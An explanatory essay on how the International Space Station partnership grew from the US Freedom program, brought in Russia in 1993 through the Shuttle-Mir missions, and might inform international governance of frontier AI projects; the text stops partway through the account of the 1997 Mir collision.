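# The International Space Station partnership: a US-led program opened to a former rival, and its fit with frontier AI

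## Space Station Freedom and its first partners

The International Space Station is a research laboratory about 400 kilometers above the Earth, built by the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. Crews have lived aboard it since November 2000. It began as an American project, which the United States announced in 1984. Europe, Japan and Canada signed on in 1988, and in 1993 the United States invited Russia, the main successor to its old rival in space, the Soviet Union. The station's history offers evidence on whether a state that leads a strategic technology program can bring in other states, including a former rival, and keep control.

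A frontier AI project is an effort to build the most capable AI systems of its time, whether run by a state, companies or several states. It is expensive, draws on chips and talent from several countries, and could leave outsiders at the mercy of whoever controls the result. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of democratic states in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. A proposal in Lawfare would have the American and Chinese governments put their AI investments into one joint laboratory. Planners have also looked to history for models. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says they most often choose the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, and argues for the satellite organization Intelsat instead. The space station is another candidate.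 In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach credits its survival through the collapse of US-Russian relations to a design that made each side depend on the other.

### What a station needs to stay in orbit

The station was too large for any rocket to lift in one piece, so the builders launched it in parts and joined them in orbit. Under the agreements, each part is an "element", meaning a module or major piece of hardware that one partner provides, registers and normally owns.

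The station flies in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, and circles the planet about every 90 minutes. Drag from traces of air at that height steadily lowers the orbit. Engines have to push the station back up from time to time, a maneuver known as reboost, or it would eventually fall. The station also needs attitude control, which keeps it oriented so that antennas point the right way and arriving ships can dock. Heavy spinning gyroscopes provide most of this control without fuel, but they can absorb only so much turning force before thrusters have to take over. Solar arrays supply electricity, and batteries cover the part of each orbit spent in the Earth's shadow. Supply ships bring food, water, gases, spare parts and propellant.

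A permanent crew also needs a lifeboat, a spacecraft that stays docked and can take everyone home after a fire, a leak or a medical emergency. The American space shuttle, the reusable winged craft that was to carry most of the station into orbit, could not serve as one because it could stay in orbit for no more than 16 days, even with the upgrades NASA had made by 1993. For most of the year, no shuttle would have been at the station.

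Five agencies run the station: NASA for the United States, Roscosmos for Russia, the European Space Agency (ESA), the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) and the Canadian Space Agency (CSA). They represent the five partners to the station agreement, in which the European governments count as one partner. The station has two technically distinct segments, a Russian one and a US one that includes the European, Japanese and Canadian elements. NASA's *The International Space Station*, a web page updated in July 2024, describes how the segments share the work. Houston commands the US segment, and Moscow commands the Russian segment. The Russian segment and Russian cargo ships provide the propulsion, apart from small reboosts by one American cargo ship. American gyroscopes control the station's orientation from day to day, with Russian thrusters as backup. American solar arrays send extra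 power to the Russian segment, and NASA's relay satellites carry most of the communications.

The United States first set out to build a station called Freedom, for which NASA was to supply the power, the propulsion and nearly everything else needed to keep it running.

### Reagan's directive and invitation

President Ronald Reagan announced the station in his State of the Union address on 25 January 1984. NASA's *President Reagan's Statement on the International Space Station* quotes him directing the agency to build "a permanently manned space station and to do it within a decade." Reagan told Congress that Americans were first and best in space because they were free, then said that NASA would invite other countries to take part. The speech refers to "our friends" and "other countries"; the familiar phrase "friends and allies" comes from a 1988 document.

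The invitation was partly political. NASA's *President Reagan Calls for Space Station* places the speech in a period of heightened tension with the Soviet Union, and Reagan addressed his offer to countries "who share our goals." Three days later, in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1984), he described the station as a base for scientific, commercial and industrial work and a stepping stone to further goals. NASA's first plans were similarly ambitious. NASA's *40 Years Ago* describes a plan for three separate platforms, which would together house experiments, observe the Earth and the sky, service satellites and prepare missions into deep space.

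Europe and Canada had already worked on the shuttle program when NASA approached them about the station. Europe had built Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the shuttle's cargo bay, and Canada had built the shuttle's robot arm. The preamble to the 1998 station agreement, which the Government of Canada publishes among its laws, mentions both. NASA's administrator wrote to the head of ESA in April 1984, and in January 1985 ESA's ministers passed a resolution on taking part. By June 1985, NASA had preliminary design agreements in force with Canada, Japan and ESA.

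### The 1988 agreement

The United States, Japan, Canada and nine European states signed the full agreement in Washington on 29 September 1988. Discovery launched the same day on the first shuttle flight since the loss of Challenger in January 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station* reported that Secretary of State George Shultz presented the project at the ceremony as a symbol of countries that valued political and economic freedom. The newspaper put the total cost at $23 billion, of which the United States would pay two-thirds.

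Separate memorandums between NASA and each ally set out the details. NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1988) lists the hardware that every party promised, and the table below shows it alongside the costs reported in the Los Angeles Times. The American figure excludes shuttle launches.

| Party | Elements promised in 1988 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Truss (the station's backbone), 75 kilowatts of solar power, propulsion, living quarters for up to eight, a laboratory, four connecting nodes, an airlock, cargo carriers, a platform in polar orbit | $16 billion |
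| Europe | A laboratory attached to the station, a second laboratory that would fly separately between servicing visits, a polar platform | $4.2 billion |
| Japan | A laboratory with an outdoor deck for experiments, its own airlock and robot arm, at least two supply modules | $2 billion |
| Canada | A mobile robotic system for assembly and outside repairs, a dexterous robot for finer work, a maintenance depot | $1 billion |

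Europe and Japan were adding places to do research. If either had dropped out, the station would have lost a laboratory but kept its power and its orbit. The station depended more on Canada, whose robots were to play the leading part in assembling it and maintaining its exterior, so the memorandum describes the Canadian contribution as an essential part of the infrastructure. Even Canada relied on NASA, which was to provide the transporter that would carry the Canadian system along the truss.

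The memorandum also made NASA responsible for overall coordination and direction, and for engineering the parts into one system. NASA was to set the overall safety and reliability requirements in consultation with its partners, then check that ESA's own requirements met them. It had to certify each element before it could launch on the shuttle. ESA planned to launch its free-flying laboratory on its own Ariane 5 rocket, but NASA still had to certify that craft before it could come to the station for servicing. Margaret Finarelli, who headed NASA's space station policy division, told reporters that decisions would rest on consensus. That may well have been the intended working style, but the memorandum left NASA, which had the launch vehicle and the core hardware, in a strong position whenever consensus failed.

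Opening the station to foreign partners made it somewhat less useful to the US military. The 1988 agreement allowed national security uses, and each partner decided whether a proposed use of its own laboratory was peaceful. But Defense Department officials told Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that the presence of foreigners would limit their interest in using the station for classified work. The loss was probably small, because GAO's *Space Station* (1993) found that the department had no formal requirement for a crewed station.

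The allies had made their projects dependent on decisions in Washington. The European and Japanese laboratories had nothing to attach to until NASA built the truss, nodes and power supply, so any American budget cut that delayed this core would also delay the laboratories.

### Why Freedom was in trouble by early 1993

By the time Reagan named the station Freedom in July 1988, NASA had already redesigned it. Engineers had judged the original layout, with two long vertical keels, too complex to build. They replaced it with a single truss that had the crew modules near the middle and solar arrays at the ends, and they narrowed the station's purpose to research in near-weightlessness. NASA made further redesigns as Congress trimmed the budget, including a major restructuring in 1991, and each one removed capabilities. To save money and weight, one redesign eliminated the laboratory windows through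 which military researchers had hoped to observe the Earth.

The schedule slipped as the design changed. The 1988 memorandum scheduled the first launch for January 1994, a permanent crew for 1995 and a finished station for November 1996. When the Los Angeles Times reported the signing of the agreement, it already gave later dates, with assembly running from 1995 to 1998. By March 1993 NASA did not expect a permanent crew before 2000.

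Costs are harder to follow because the estimates cover different things. In 1984 Reagan and NASA promised a station for no more than $8 billion, as Time recalled, and the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station to Cost $94 Billion, GAO Says* gives the same starting figure. In March 1993 NASA estimated $31.3 billion through fiscal 2000. That includes inflation, several years of operations and NASA staff salaries, so comparing the two figures overstates how much the hardware's price grew. But development alone accounted for $17 billion, for a station that would do less than the one Reagan had announced.

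GAO thought even $31.3 billion was too low. It added about $4 billion for a crew lifeboat, a centrifuge facility and scientific experiments, which NASA had left out. NASA compared the centrifuge and the experiments to cargo on a plane, which isn't counted in the plane's price. GAO replied that both were being built to the station's particular requirements and belonged in its cost.

A larger disagreement was over how to count the cost of shuttle flights. NASA charged the station only the marginal cost of each flight, meaning the fuel and other supplies used by one extra launch, arguing that the shuttle would fly with or without a station. GAO's *Space Station* (1994) put the marginal cost at about $40 million a flight and the average cost, which spread the shuttle program's fixed costs over the planned launches, at $373 million. GAO preferred the average because the station would take up most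 of the shuttle's flights for years, and Congress might cut the shuttle program back if there were no station. Using the average, the station would cost $43 billion to permanent occupancy and at least $121 billion through 2027.

GAO's argument seems better for a legislature deciding whether to build the station at all. NASA's method suits a smaller decision, such as adding one flight to a program that will go ahead regardless. A NASA official conceded the wider point in June 1993, telling the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the agency had "never told the American people what the space station was going to cost," because it had carried much of the research and operations spending elsewhere in its budget.

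Accounting does not explain all of the cost growth. A review team attributed the new growth in early 1993 mainly to an immature design, rising overhead rates, and productivity gains that contractors had assumed in their bids but did not achieve. NASA added that the station's avionics, its electronic control systems, had turned out more complex and expensive than expected.

By the time the United States gave up on Freedom, it had spent $11.2 billion over fiscal years 1985 through 1993 on designing and developing the earlier versions of the International Space Station, according to GAO's *Space Station* (1995). A NASA estimate of $10.3 billion for the same period is consistent with that figure, because it leaves out civil service staff, which GAO's 1993 table lists at $0.9 billion. NASA expected to carry about 75 percent of the design work over into the next station, but after nine years the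 program had not put any hardware in orbit. Veggeberg's *President to Space Station: Cut the Fat or Face the Ax* (1993) reported that NASA officials had warned that Congress would cancel Freedom unless a new design halved the cost of developing and deploying it.

### What Russia had

The Soviet Union had meanwhile been flying stations since the early 1970s. Its first series, the small Salyut stations, received crews on and off until the mid-1980s. By the autumn of 1988, Soviet cosmonauts had spent more than 4,700 person-days in orbit aboard Salyut and its successor, about three times the American total. The only American station until then, Skylab, had housed three crews in 1973 and 1974, the last for 84 days.

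Mir, the successor to Salyut, was launched in 1986 and passed to Russia when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It was modular, like the station NASA was still designing. Its core had six docking ports and held the living quarters, and by 1993 three more modules were attached, for astrophysics, logistics and materials processing. One stay aboard had lasted 366 days. In May 1993 Mir was the only space station in operation.

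GAO reported that Mir was thought to be past its design life and that some people doubted its structural soundness, although Russia planned to add two more modules in 1994. Russia's intended replacement, Mir-2, would have had more power and possibly a truss like Freedom's. Observers of the Russian program thought it would probably launch around 1997, but Russia was short of money and the details were unclear. One expert compared the uncertainty around Mir-2 to that around Freedom.

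The United States had the larger budget and three committed allies, but it could not finish its station at an acceptable price. Russia had working hardware and years of experience, but little money to replace what was wearing out. In March 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered NASA to redesign Freedom and to consider using Russian equipment. NASA had estimated that a new lifeboat for the station would cost about $1.7 billion, and by May it was studying whether a modified Soyuz, the capsule that carried Russian crews to Mir, could do the job for less.

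## Why the United States invited Russia in 1993

Clinton ordered the redesign after several weeks of argument over whether to have a station at all. Some of his advisers, including budget director Leon Panetta, suggested canceling Freedom. Clinton instead asked for a much cheaper design, and the redesign guidelines included a line about considering "new opportunities for Russian participation." *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) traces how that idea led to a full partnership by December. NASA paid for the study but gave Logsdon and Millar full independence.

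### An offer at Vancouver and a redesign without Russia

The proposal to merge the two countries' stations came from the Russian side. On 16 March 1993, Yuri Koptev, head of the new civilian Russian Space Agency (RSA, the forerunner of Roscosmos), and Yuri Semenov, head of Energia, Russia's lead company for human spaceflight, wrote to NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin. They suggested that "unification" of the two efforts could save billions of dollars. In 1991 the United States had turned down a far smaller Soviet proposal, to dock the shuttle with Mir, reportedly because three departments worried about technology transfer and national security. President George H. W. Bush accepted one such docking in 1992.

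Meanwhile, the Clinton White House was looking for something striking to offer President Boris Yeltsin at the two presidents' first summit, in Vancouver on 3 and 4 April. Clinton had decided to back Yeltsin against members of the Russian parliament who wanted to remove him. Most of the summit concerned a $1.6 billion aid package, but the presidents also agreed to cooperate in space. They set up a commission on energy and space under Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin, which handled nearly everything that followed.

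The idea stalled in Washington. Clinton's science adviser first told NASA to give "full consideration" to Russian technology, then wrote on 13 April that the White House had not decided to base the redesign on it. Logsdon and Millar attribute the retreat to disagreements inside the administration, with Congress, and with at least some of the station's foreign partners. A team of Russian engineers and officials who had come to advise on the redesign left in early May, frustrated and without an agreement.

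NASA's redesign team presented three options on 9 June. None used much Russian hardware beyond the Soyuz lifeboat. On 17 June Clinton picked the first option, Alpha, which reused many parts designed for Freedom. That month the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep funding the station, the closest vote the program faced. Both decisions came before anyone had settled Russia's role.

### The rocket engines for India

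A Russian export contract was blocking broader cooperation. Glavkosmos, a Russian company that traded in space goods, had agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organization two cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold fuel, and the technology to build more. The United States held that the sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement under which 23 countries then limited exports of missiles and the means to make them. In 1992, the United States imposed trade sanctions on both organizations. Russia, which did not belong to the regime, argued that such specialized equipment would be hard to turn into a weapon.

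At Vancouver, Yeltsin reportedly said that Russia might cancel if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans replied that a role in the station and access to the commercial launch market should be incentive enough. The US government could open or close that market at will because most communications satellites were American or had American parts, and their owners needed a US export license to ship one to a Russian launch site.

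The administration then made the link explicit. Chernomyrdin postponed a June visit to Washington after American officials told him that nothing would proceed until the engine sale was resolved. The United States threatened wider sanctions, which would have shut Russia out of commercial launches, and set a deadline of 15 July. Clinton and Yeltsin discussed the sale after the G7 summit on 10 July, and on the 15th Russia agreed to abide by the regime. It could still deliver engines to India but would withhold the manufacturing know-how, which American officials considered the greater military danger. The next day, NASA and RSA signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station.

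The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that American officials had held out the prospect of "billions" in contracts if Russia stopped the sale. According to the India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), a hostile account, Koptev told the Russian parliament that staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from the Indian contract, and that canceling would remove a potential competitor in the launch business. Koptev was defending an unpopular decision, and Russia did not have to give up the whole contract. Still, the figures show that the head of the Russian program presented the choice to parliament as a trade.

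### The exchange

Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the main agreements in Washington on 2 September. Russia formally promised to follow the regime's rules for missile-related exports. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993) states that the July settlement had "cleared the way" for cooperation in space. The United States opened the launch market to Russian rockets on agreed terms. The two governments also adopted a three-phase plan for human spaceflight: shuttle missions to Mir, then an interim station made of a Russian module and an American laboratory, then a permanent station with the other partners. NASA would pay Russia $400 million for services in the first two phases.

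In return for the money and the market access, the Americans expected their astronauts to spend a total of two years aboard Mir, which would give NASA the long-mission experience it lacked. They also expected Russia to contribute a service module with living quarters (later named Zvezda), three research modules, a docking module, solar arrays and deliveries of propellant. With these contributions, the planned crew rose from four to six. Two people had to run the station in either case, so the number free for research would double.

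US officials also hoped to keep Russian engineers at home. Roald Sagdeev, who had directed Soviet space science before emigrating to Maryland, argued during the 1993 debate that a joint station would give those engineers legitimate work when foreign dictators were offering them money. The two Russian companies with the most at stake, Energia and Khrunichev, also built military spacecraft and missile parts.

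The partnership brought Russia money and a successor to Mir. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a study for Congress, put NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million over fiscal years 1994 to 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public funds to Russian organizations. The December protocol, reprinted in *1992 and Subsequent U.S.-U.S.S.R. Space Agreements*, called for joining a next-generation Mir module to an American laboratory in 1997. NASA was to pay for the first module, a Russian-built space tug called the FGB that would provide early propulsion and guidance.

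Goldin and Koptev signed a detailed plan on 1 November. Members of Congress who had supported the station were skeptical at first. They had doubts about the Russian economy, suspected hidden costs, and disliked rewarding a former enemy in a way that might put Americans out of work. Clinton and Gore called congressional leaders to the White House on 29 November, and the Washington Post reported that the leaders agreed unanimously to support the project. The existing partners issued their joint invitation on 6 December.

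Ten days later, in Moscow, Chernomyrdin announced that Russia accepted, and he and Gore signed a joint statement on how Russia would enter the partnership. The official papers date Russia's acceptance to 17 December. The Russian government's future was uncertain at the time. Yeltsin's opponents had attempted a coup that autumn, and Russia had just held parliamentary elections. AIP's *Agreement on U.S.-Russian Space Cooperation Signed* (1993) argued that the election results made cooperation with the West more timely. Deseret News' *U.S., Moscow Forge Space Partnership* (1993) reported that both governments insisted the uncertainty would not deter them.

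### The claim that Russia would save money

NASA told Congress that the partnership would save money. In September 1993 it had estimated that Alpha would need $19.4 billion from fiscal 1994 until assembly ended in September 2003. With Russia as a partner, it said, the figure would fall to $17.4 billion and assembly would end in June 2002.

Most of that $2 billion came from the earlier finish. NASA counted costs only until assembly was complete, so finishing 15 months sooner removed $1.6 billion in operating and research costs from the total. The station would still have to be run and paid for during those 15 months. Finishing early also required NASA to spend faster on construction, although the administration had capped the program at $2.1 billion a year. NASA expected Russian hardware contributions to free up the money it needed under the cap.

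GAO checked this in July 1994 and found no net savings that could finance a faster schedule. NASA had expected to save $0.5 billion by not having to buy Soyuz lifeboats, but Russia agreed to supply them only until assembly was complete. NASA had also assumed that Russia would supply all the station's oxygen and nitrogen, but Russia agreed to supply only some of it. GAO's revised estimates, in the table below, cover the station's own budget and costs that NASA budgeted elsewhere.

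| Effect of Russian participation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Station budget** | |
| Cheaper FGB, less propellant and fewer spare parts to supply | −$0.5 billion |
| Support for the Mir flights, a fourth solar array, integration work and other additions | +$0.9 billion |
| **Elsewhere in NASA's budget** | |
| Contract with RSA | +$400 million |
| Two more shuttle flights for assembly | +$746 million |
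| Shuttle improvements for the new orbit | +$185 million |
| A second shuttle able to dock with Mir, and four more flights there | +$44 million |
| Measures to cope with a shorter launch window | +$10–20 million |

Together these add about $1.8 billion in costs. NASA objected to counting the second group at all, and it again priced shuttle flights at their marginal cost, while GAO used the average. Using NASA's price for the two extra flights lowers the total to roughly $1.1 billion. Excluding the whole second group still leaves the station budget $0.4 billion worse off. NASA kept its $17.4 billion target but now planned to meet it largely through cuts unrelated to Russia, such as deleting hardware and reducing tests.

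The promise that working with Russia would save time proved somewhat more accurate. Under Alpha, crews would have begun living aboard between shuttle visits in 2003, and NASA's plan with Russia moved that to 1998. The first long-term crew arrived in November 2000, about two years later than the new plan but still earlier than Alpha's date. Alpha might also have slipped, given Freedom's delays, so this comparison probably understates how much time Russia's participation saved.

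### Moving the orbit

Many of the extra costs came from the decision to raise the inclination of the station's orbit, which is its angle to the equator. A rocket cannot fly directly into an orbit whose inclination is lower than the latitude of its launch site. NASA had planned an inclination of 28.5 degrees (28.8 in GAO's reports), the latitude of its Florida launch site, but Russia launched its crews from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, at about 46 degrees north. In June 1993, a White House panel under Charles Vest, the president of MIT, recommended that NASA raise the inclination to 51.6 degrees so that Russian rockets could reach the station.

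The steeper orbit reduced the payload the shuttle could carry on every flight, because a launch toward it from Florida gets less help from the Earth's rotation than a launch due east. In its first report, in June 1994, GAO put the loss at 13,000 pounds, about a third of the shuttle's payload. The daily launch window also shrank from 50 minutes to five, because the launch site now passed quickly through the plane of the station's orbit.

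NASA planned to recover the lost lift mainly with a lighter fuel tank made of an aluminum-lithium alloy, which would add about 8,000 pounds. NASA had wanted the $350 million tank for Alpha anyway, so GAO attributed only the other $185 million of improvements to Russian participation. Since the same tank would have allowed even heavier loads to the lower orbit, the station needed two more assembly flights even if every improvement worked. By the end of June 1994, NASA had found that it needed another 1,200 pounds of lift beyond the original plan. One fallback, using disposable boosters on two flights, would have cost about $150 million.

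In return, NASA got a second way to reach the station. The Vest panel based its case on safety and backup transport, with Russian participation as a further benefit. In his essay *Ralpha*, Pike (1993), space policy director of the Federation of American Scientists, explains why backup transport mattered. NASA put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 78 for each shuttle flight and had scheduled 80 flights for the decade. Those figures implied about a 64 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle. Pike thought that another accident before construction was well under way could end the station, and perhaps American human spaceflight with it. With a Russian route, crews could keep flying while NASA repaired or replaced the shuttle.

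### The allies

The United States kept Europe, Japan and Canada informed but negotiated the terms with Russia alone. In September, Gore and Chernomyrdin unveiled an artist's picture of the new station with American and Russian hardware at its core. The allies did not formally agree to explore Russian membership until 16 October, in Paris. They first met the Russians as a group in Montreal on 7 November, six days after NASA and RSA had signed their detailed plan.

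In ESA's *Joint statement Space Station Heads of Agencies meeting* (1993), the three allied agencies publicly thanked NASA and RSA for the information and for their efforts. But joint communiqués are poor evidence of what governments think, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the decision to invite Russia at first caused "considerable strain." Years of American redesigns and cost increases had already damaged relations. By April 1995 the Office found that working relationships were developing more smoothly, though hard negotiations remained.

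The allies stood to lose from Russian entry. Under the 1988 agreement, the United States received a share of the European and Japanese laboratories in return for supplying the station's infrastructure, the systems that keep it running. Russia would now supply infrastructure as well and would expect a share of the station's resources. NASA estimated that Russian entry would raise the average electrical power available for research and other users from 42 to 73 kilowatts. Russia would get 27 of the extra 31 kilowatts, leaving four for the United States and all its other partners.

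The invitation needed the allies' agreement, but refusing would have endangered a program that the House had nearly ended in June, and their own laboratories with it. The allies also had their own interests in Russia. ESA budgeted more than $320 million for space cooperation with it, mostly for European hardware on the Russian part of the station. In their joint invitation, the partner governments cited Russia's experience in human spaceflight and their shared wish for broader relations with it (Space Station Partnership, 1993). They also agreed that the enlarged partnership would operate consistently with the 1988 agreement. This gave the allies a legal starting point for the talks on amending that agreement, which began in April 1994.

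### Foreign policy, votes or hardware

Leon Fuerth, Gore's national security adviser and one of the main architects of the invitation, later described the aim as a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble." The order of events supports his account, even though participants tend to remember their motives as high-minded. The White House decided in March to offer Yeltsin space cooperation, before NASA had finished a redesign and before the House vote. It was then willing to hold up the whole arrangement over Russia's sale of rocket engines to India, which had no bearing on whether the station would work.

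Pike stresses the program's survival at home. He argues that Freedom had been a Cold War project, and that once the Cold War ended, its scientific and commercial justifications were too weak to sustain it. Without Russia, in his view, cancellation was "just a matter of time." The votes fit this account. After surviving by one vote in June 1993, the station passed comfortably in the Senate in September and in the House in November, and in 1994 its House margin was more than 100. But NASA had also cut the station's cost, and nobody can tell from the totals how much each change helped. Even Pike, who favored the merger, credits Russia with only part of the improvement. Panetta had recommended cancellation before Vancouver, so concern for the program may have influenced the offer from the start.

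Technical need explains less of the decision because, although Russian equipment was useful, NASA would have bought much of what it needed under the Alpha plan, including the FGB, Soyuz lifeboats and docking systems. The savings claim does not settle the matter either way, since GAO's audit came months after the decision and officials may have believed NASA's figures in 1993. GAO also did not review foreign policy, so it put no value on the missile pledge or on support for Yeltsin.

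The motives reinforced one another, and people in Washington could support the deal for different reasons. Foreign policy best explains the form the deal took. If the main goal had been cheap hardware, NASA could have kept buying it from Russia under Alpha, which left the station in its original orbit and gave Russia no rights in it.

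## The Shuttle–Mir missions as a trial of the partnership

The three-phase plan of September 1993 put the least binding work first. In Phase One, the shuttle would fly to Mir and Americans would live there, but each country would keep its own complete space program. If Russia had failed at that stage, NASA would have lost access to Mir, but the astronaut aboard could have come home on a Soyuz or the next shuttle. If the United States had failed, Russia would have lost money and cargo deliveries.

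The later phases carried more risk. *Inspector General's Letter to Congress Concerning the Shuttle-Mir Program* (1997), by NASA's inspector general, Roberta Gross, described Phase Two as ten assembly flights, seven of them American, two Russian and one joint. The first would launch the FGB tug, which the early station would need for propulsion, so a Russian failure could leave American hardware unable to stay in orbit. Phase Three added 26 flights, including some by Europe and Japan, and by then a failure on either side would also endanger the allies' laboratories.

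### Flights, stays and payments

Phase One grew beyond its original plan. The 1992 agreement provided for one cosmonaut on the shuttle, one astronaut on Mir and one docking. At the end of 1993 the two agencies raised the number of dockings to seven. In June 1994 they signed the $400 million contract, worth about $100 million a year through 1997. The Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999) lists what NASA bought, including up to ten dockings, up to 21 months of research aboard Mir, three spacewalks by Americans, and a Russian docking mechanism and docking module. In January 1996 Goldin agreed to extend the phase through 1998 and add two more dockings, because Russia wanted to keep using Mir. By September 1997 the contract had grown to $471 million, according to Gross's testimony in the House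 Committee on Science's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight, Part I* (1997). NASA also had costs outside the contract, such as the shuttle flights.

The joint program included eleven shuttle missions. On the first, in February 1994, Sergei Krikalev became the first cosmonaut to fly on the shuttle, aboard Discovery, but the flight did not go to Mir. A year later Discovery approached to within 10 meters of Mir without docking. Shuttles then docked with the station nine times between June 1995 and June 1998. Seven Americans lived on Mir. Norman Thagard went up on a Soyuz, and the other six traveled both ways by shuttle.

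| Astronaut | Launch to landing | Days | Main trouble during the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman Thagard | March–July 1995 | 115 | Frequent use of backup oxygen canisters |
| Shannon Lucid | March–September 1996 | 188 | Late arrival of experiment hardware; a delayed return |
| John Blaha | September 1996–January 1997 | 128 | Poor communications with scientists on the ground |
| Jerry Linenger | January–May 1997 | 132 | Fire; coolant leaks |
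| Michael Foale | May–October 1997 | 144 | Collision; power losses |
| David Wolf | September 1997–January 1998 | 128 | Station largely stable |
| Andrew Thomas | January–June 1998 | 140 | Smoke from an air scrubber; computer failure |

The stays totaled 975 days, well over the two years the Americans had expected in 1993. Russia benefited from the shuttle flights as well as the payments. The shuttles carried about 15 metric tons of cargo to Mir, including water, batteries and replacements for failed Russian equipment, which allowed Russia to fly nine fewer of its uncrewed Progress cargo ships.

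### Learning to operate together

To dock with Mir, a shuttle weighing roughly 100 metric tons had to approach a station covered in fragile solar arrays. Energia supplied a docking mechanism descended from the one that had joined an Apollo and a Soyuz in 1975. Early in the program, NASA switched the shuttle's approach from along Mir's line of flight to from below. Orbital mechanics helped slow the shuttle on the new path, so its thrusters sprayed less exhaust onto the arrays. After docking, only one vehicle at a time controlled the orientation of the joined craft, so that the two control systems could not work against each other. The November 1995 flight attached a permanent docking module to Mir. Thomas Stafford, the former astronaut who led NASA's outside review team, considered that mission a good rehearsal for the first assembly flight of the new station.

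Each country kept command of its own vehicle, with Houston controlling the shuttle and Moscow controlling Mir. Before every flight, the two control centers wrote joint rules for the planned operations and likely emergencies, which left fewer decisions to negotiate during the flight. Specialists worked out matters such as orientation and procedures with their counterparts, then took recommendations to the flight directors. The centers also exchanged staff during missions.

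Doctors reached a similar compromise. Russian medical rules applied on Mir and American rules on the shuttle, with a doctor from the visiting side taking part in each case. American astronauts had regular private consultations with a NASA flight surgeon. The two countries still had different standards for air and living conditions, and the Stafford–Utkin commission found that their experts did not always contact each other promptly about problems aboard Mir. *A Framework for Multinational Medical Support for the International Space Station* (Doarn, 2021) traces the new station's medical boards and requirements to this work. All five partners set the station's medical standards by consensus, and they have rarely had to refer a disagreement to the top policy board.

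Language was a more persistent problem. Thagard, Lucid and Blaha all told NASA that astronauts needed better Russian to work safely on Mir. Late translations of experiment instructions also crowded the last months of training. The commission recommended that whole crews train together for the new station and gradually rely less on interpreters. It partly credited Foale's good Russian for his success on a spacewalk to inspect the damaged Spektr module.

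The two programs also treated equipment differently. NASA could inspect a shuttle on the ground after every mission and replace parts before they failed. Russia replaced Soyuz craft and pressure suits on a schedule, but where Mir had several backups for a unit, Russia let the unit run until it broke and then had the crew repair it. Thomas Young, an engineer who reviewed the program for NASA in 1997, thought the new station would need much of the Russian approach, because a three-person crew could not keep every spare part in orbit or do all the maintenance a ground crew does. Stafford's reviewers had found in April 1997 that Mir's reliability was questionable, but the modules Russia had added over the years gave it more ways to survive a failure.

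NASA knew too little about Mir's systems to check their safety independently. Russian officials gave Thagard and his backup, Bonnie Dunbar, diagrams of Mir's electrical system but asked them not to share them. When NASA managers requested a copy after his flight, Thagard declined, because breaking his promise might lead the Russians to withhold information that later crews needed. Gross told Congress that NASA had started the program without a rigorous safety analysis. Russian documentation was limited, and Energia and other organizations guarded proprietary information. Rebuilding the records would have been expensive and might have taken too long for the lessons to help the new station. Each country therefore certified its own vehicles, and NASA relied on Mir's apparently safe history.

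### The fire of February 1997

On 23 February 1997, a canister that made oxygen by burning a solid chemical caught fire in Mir's Kvant-1 module. It threw out a white flame up to four feet long, with sparks and molten metal. Six people were aboard because two crews were changing over. Two three-person Soyuz capsules were docked, but the fire blocked everyone's way to one of them. Gross reported that masks, extinguishers and other emergency equipment were not all clearly marked, plentiful and within reach. The crew contained the fire, which destroyed the generator but caused little other damage and left no lasting injuries.

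Moscow's control center did not tell Houston about the fire until it was over. American and Russian accounts differed, and published estimates of how long it burned range from 90 seconds to 14 minutes. Linenger later suspected that Russian officials had played the accident down because they feared the Americans would leave. NASA's managers said communication improved afterward.

Russian investigators thought that a missing gasket had misdirected the flow of oxygen and that organic contamination had helped to ignite the metal casing. The commission called the fire a random event, because Russian crews had used more than 2,000 such canisters in space and submarines had used more than 10,000 similar ones, which suggests that the canisters rarely failed. But in September 1997 Gross testified that Russia had not yet tested its theory by recreating the fire. In August 1999, two and a half years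 after the fire had threatened a NASA astronaut, the commission reported that the full failure analysis was still neither complete nor released, so NASA still had no final explanation.

More failures followed within weeks. The main oxygen generator broke down, a Progress ship could not redock and coolant leaked into the cabin. In April Stafford sent reviewers to Russia. In May he told Goldin that a month earlier he had feared Mir was in "an increasingly eroding condition" and had doubted whether Foale should replace Linenger. After the crew repaired the life support systems, Stafford recommended sending Foale, who arrived that month.

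### The collision of June 1997

On 25 June, Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, tried to dock the cargo ship Progress M-34 by remote control. Russia was testing whether a cosmonaut could do this without any instrument showing the ship's distance or closing speed. If so, Russia might be able to drop an expensive automatic system. A camera on the Progress sent a picture of Mir to a small screen inside the station. Tsibliyev had to judge the distance by comparing the size of Mir's image with a grid laid over the screen.

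The arrangement left him little chance to notice or correct an error. The ship approached from above, so Mir appeared against moving clouds and ground, although his simulator had shown only black sky. The crew had not practiced a docking for five and a half months, and Mir had no simulator aboard. The ship was moving faster than normal, and its braking engines produced less thrust than expected. There was only enough propellant for one attempt, and the crew was out of radio contact with Moscow.

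The Progress struck Spektr and punctured it. As air escaped, the crew cut the cables running through the hatch and sealed the module off, which reduced the station's power by about 35 percent. Most of the equipment and supplies for planned American experiments were inside Spektr. In mid-July, a tired crew member disconnected the wrong cable, and Mir lost power and drifted. The main computer failed in August.

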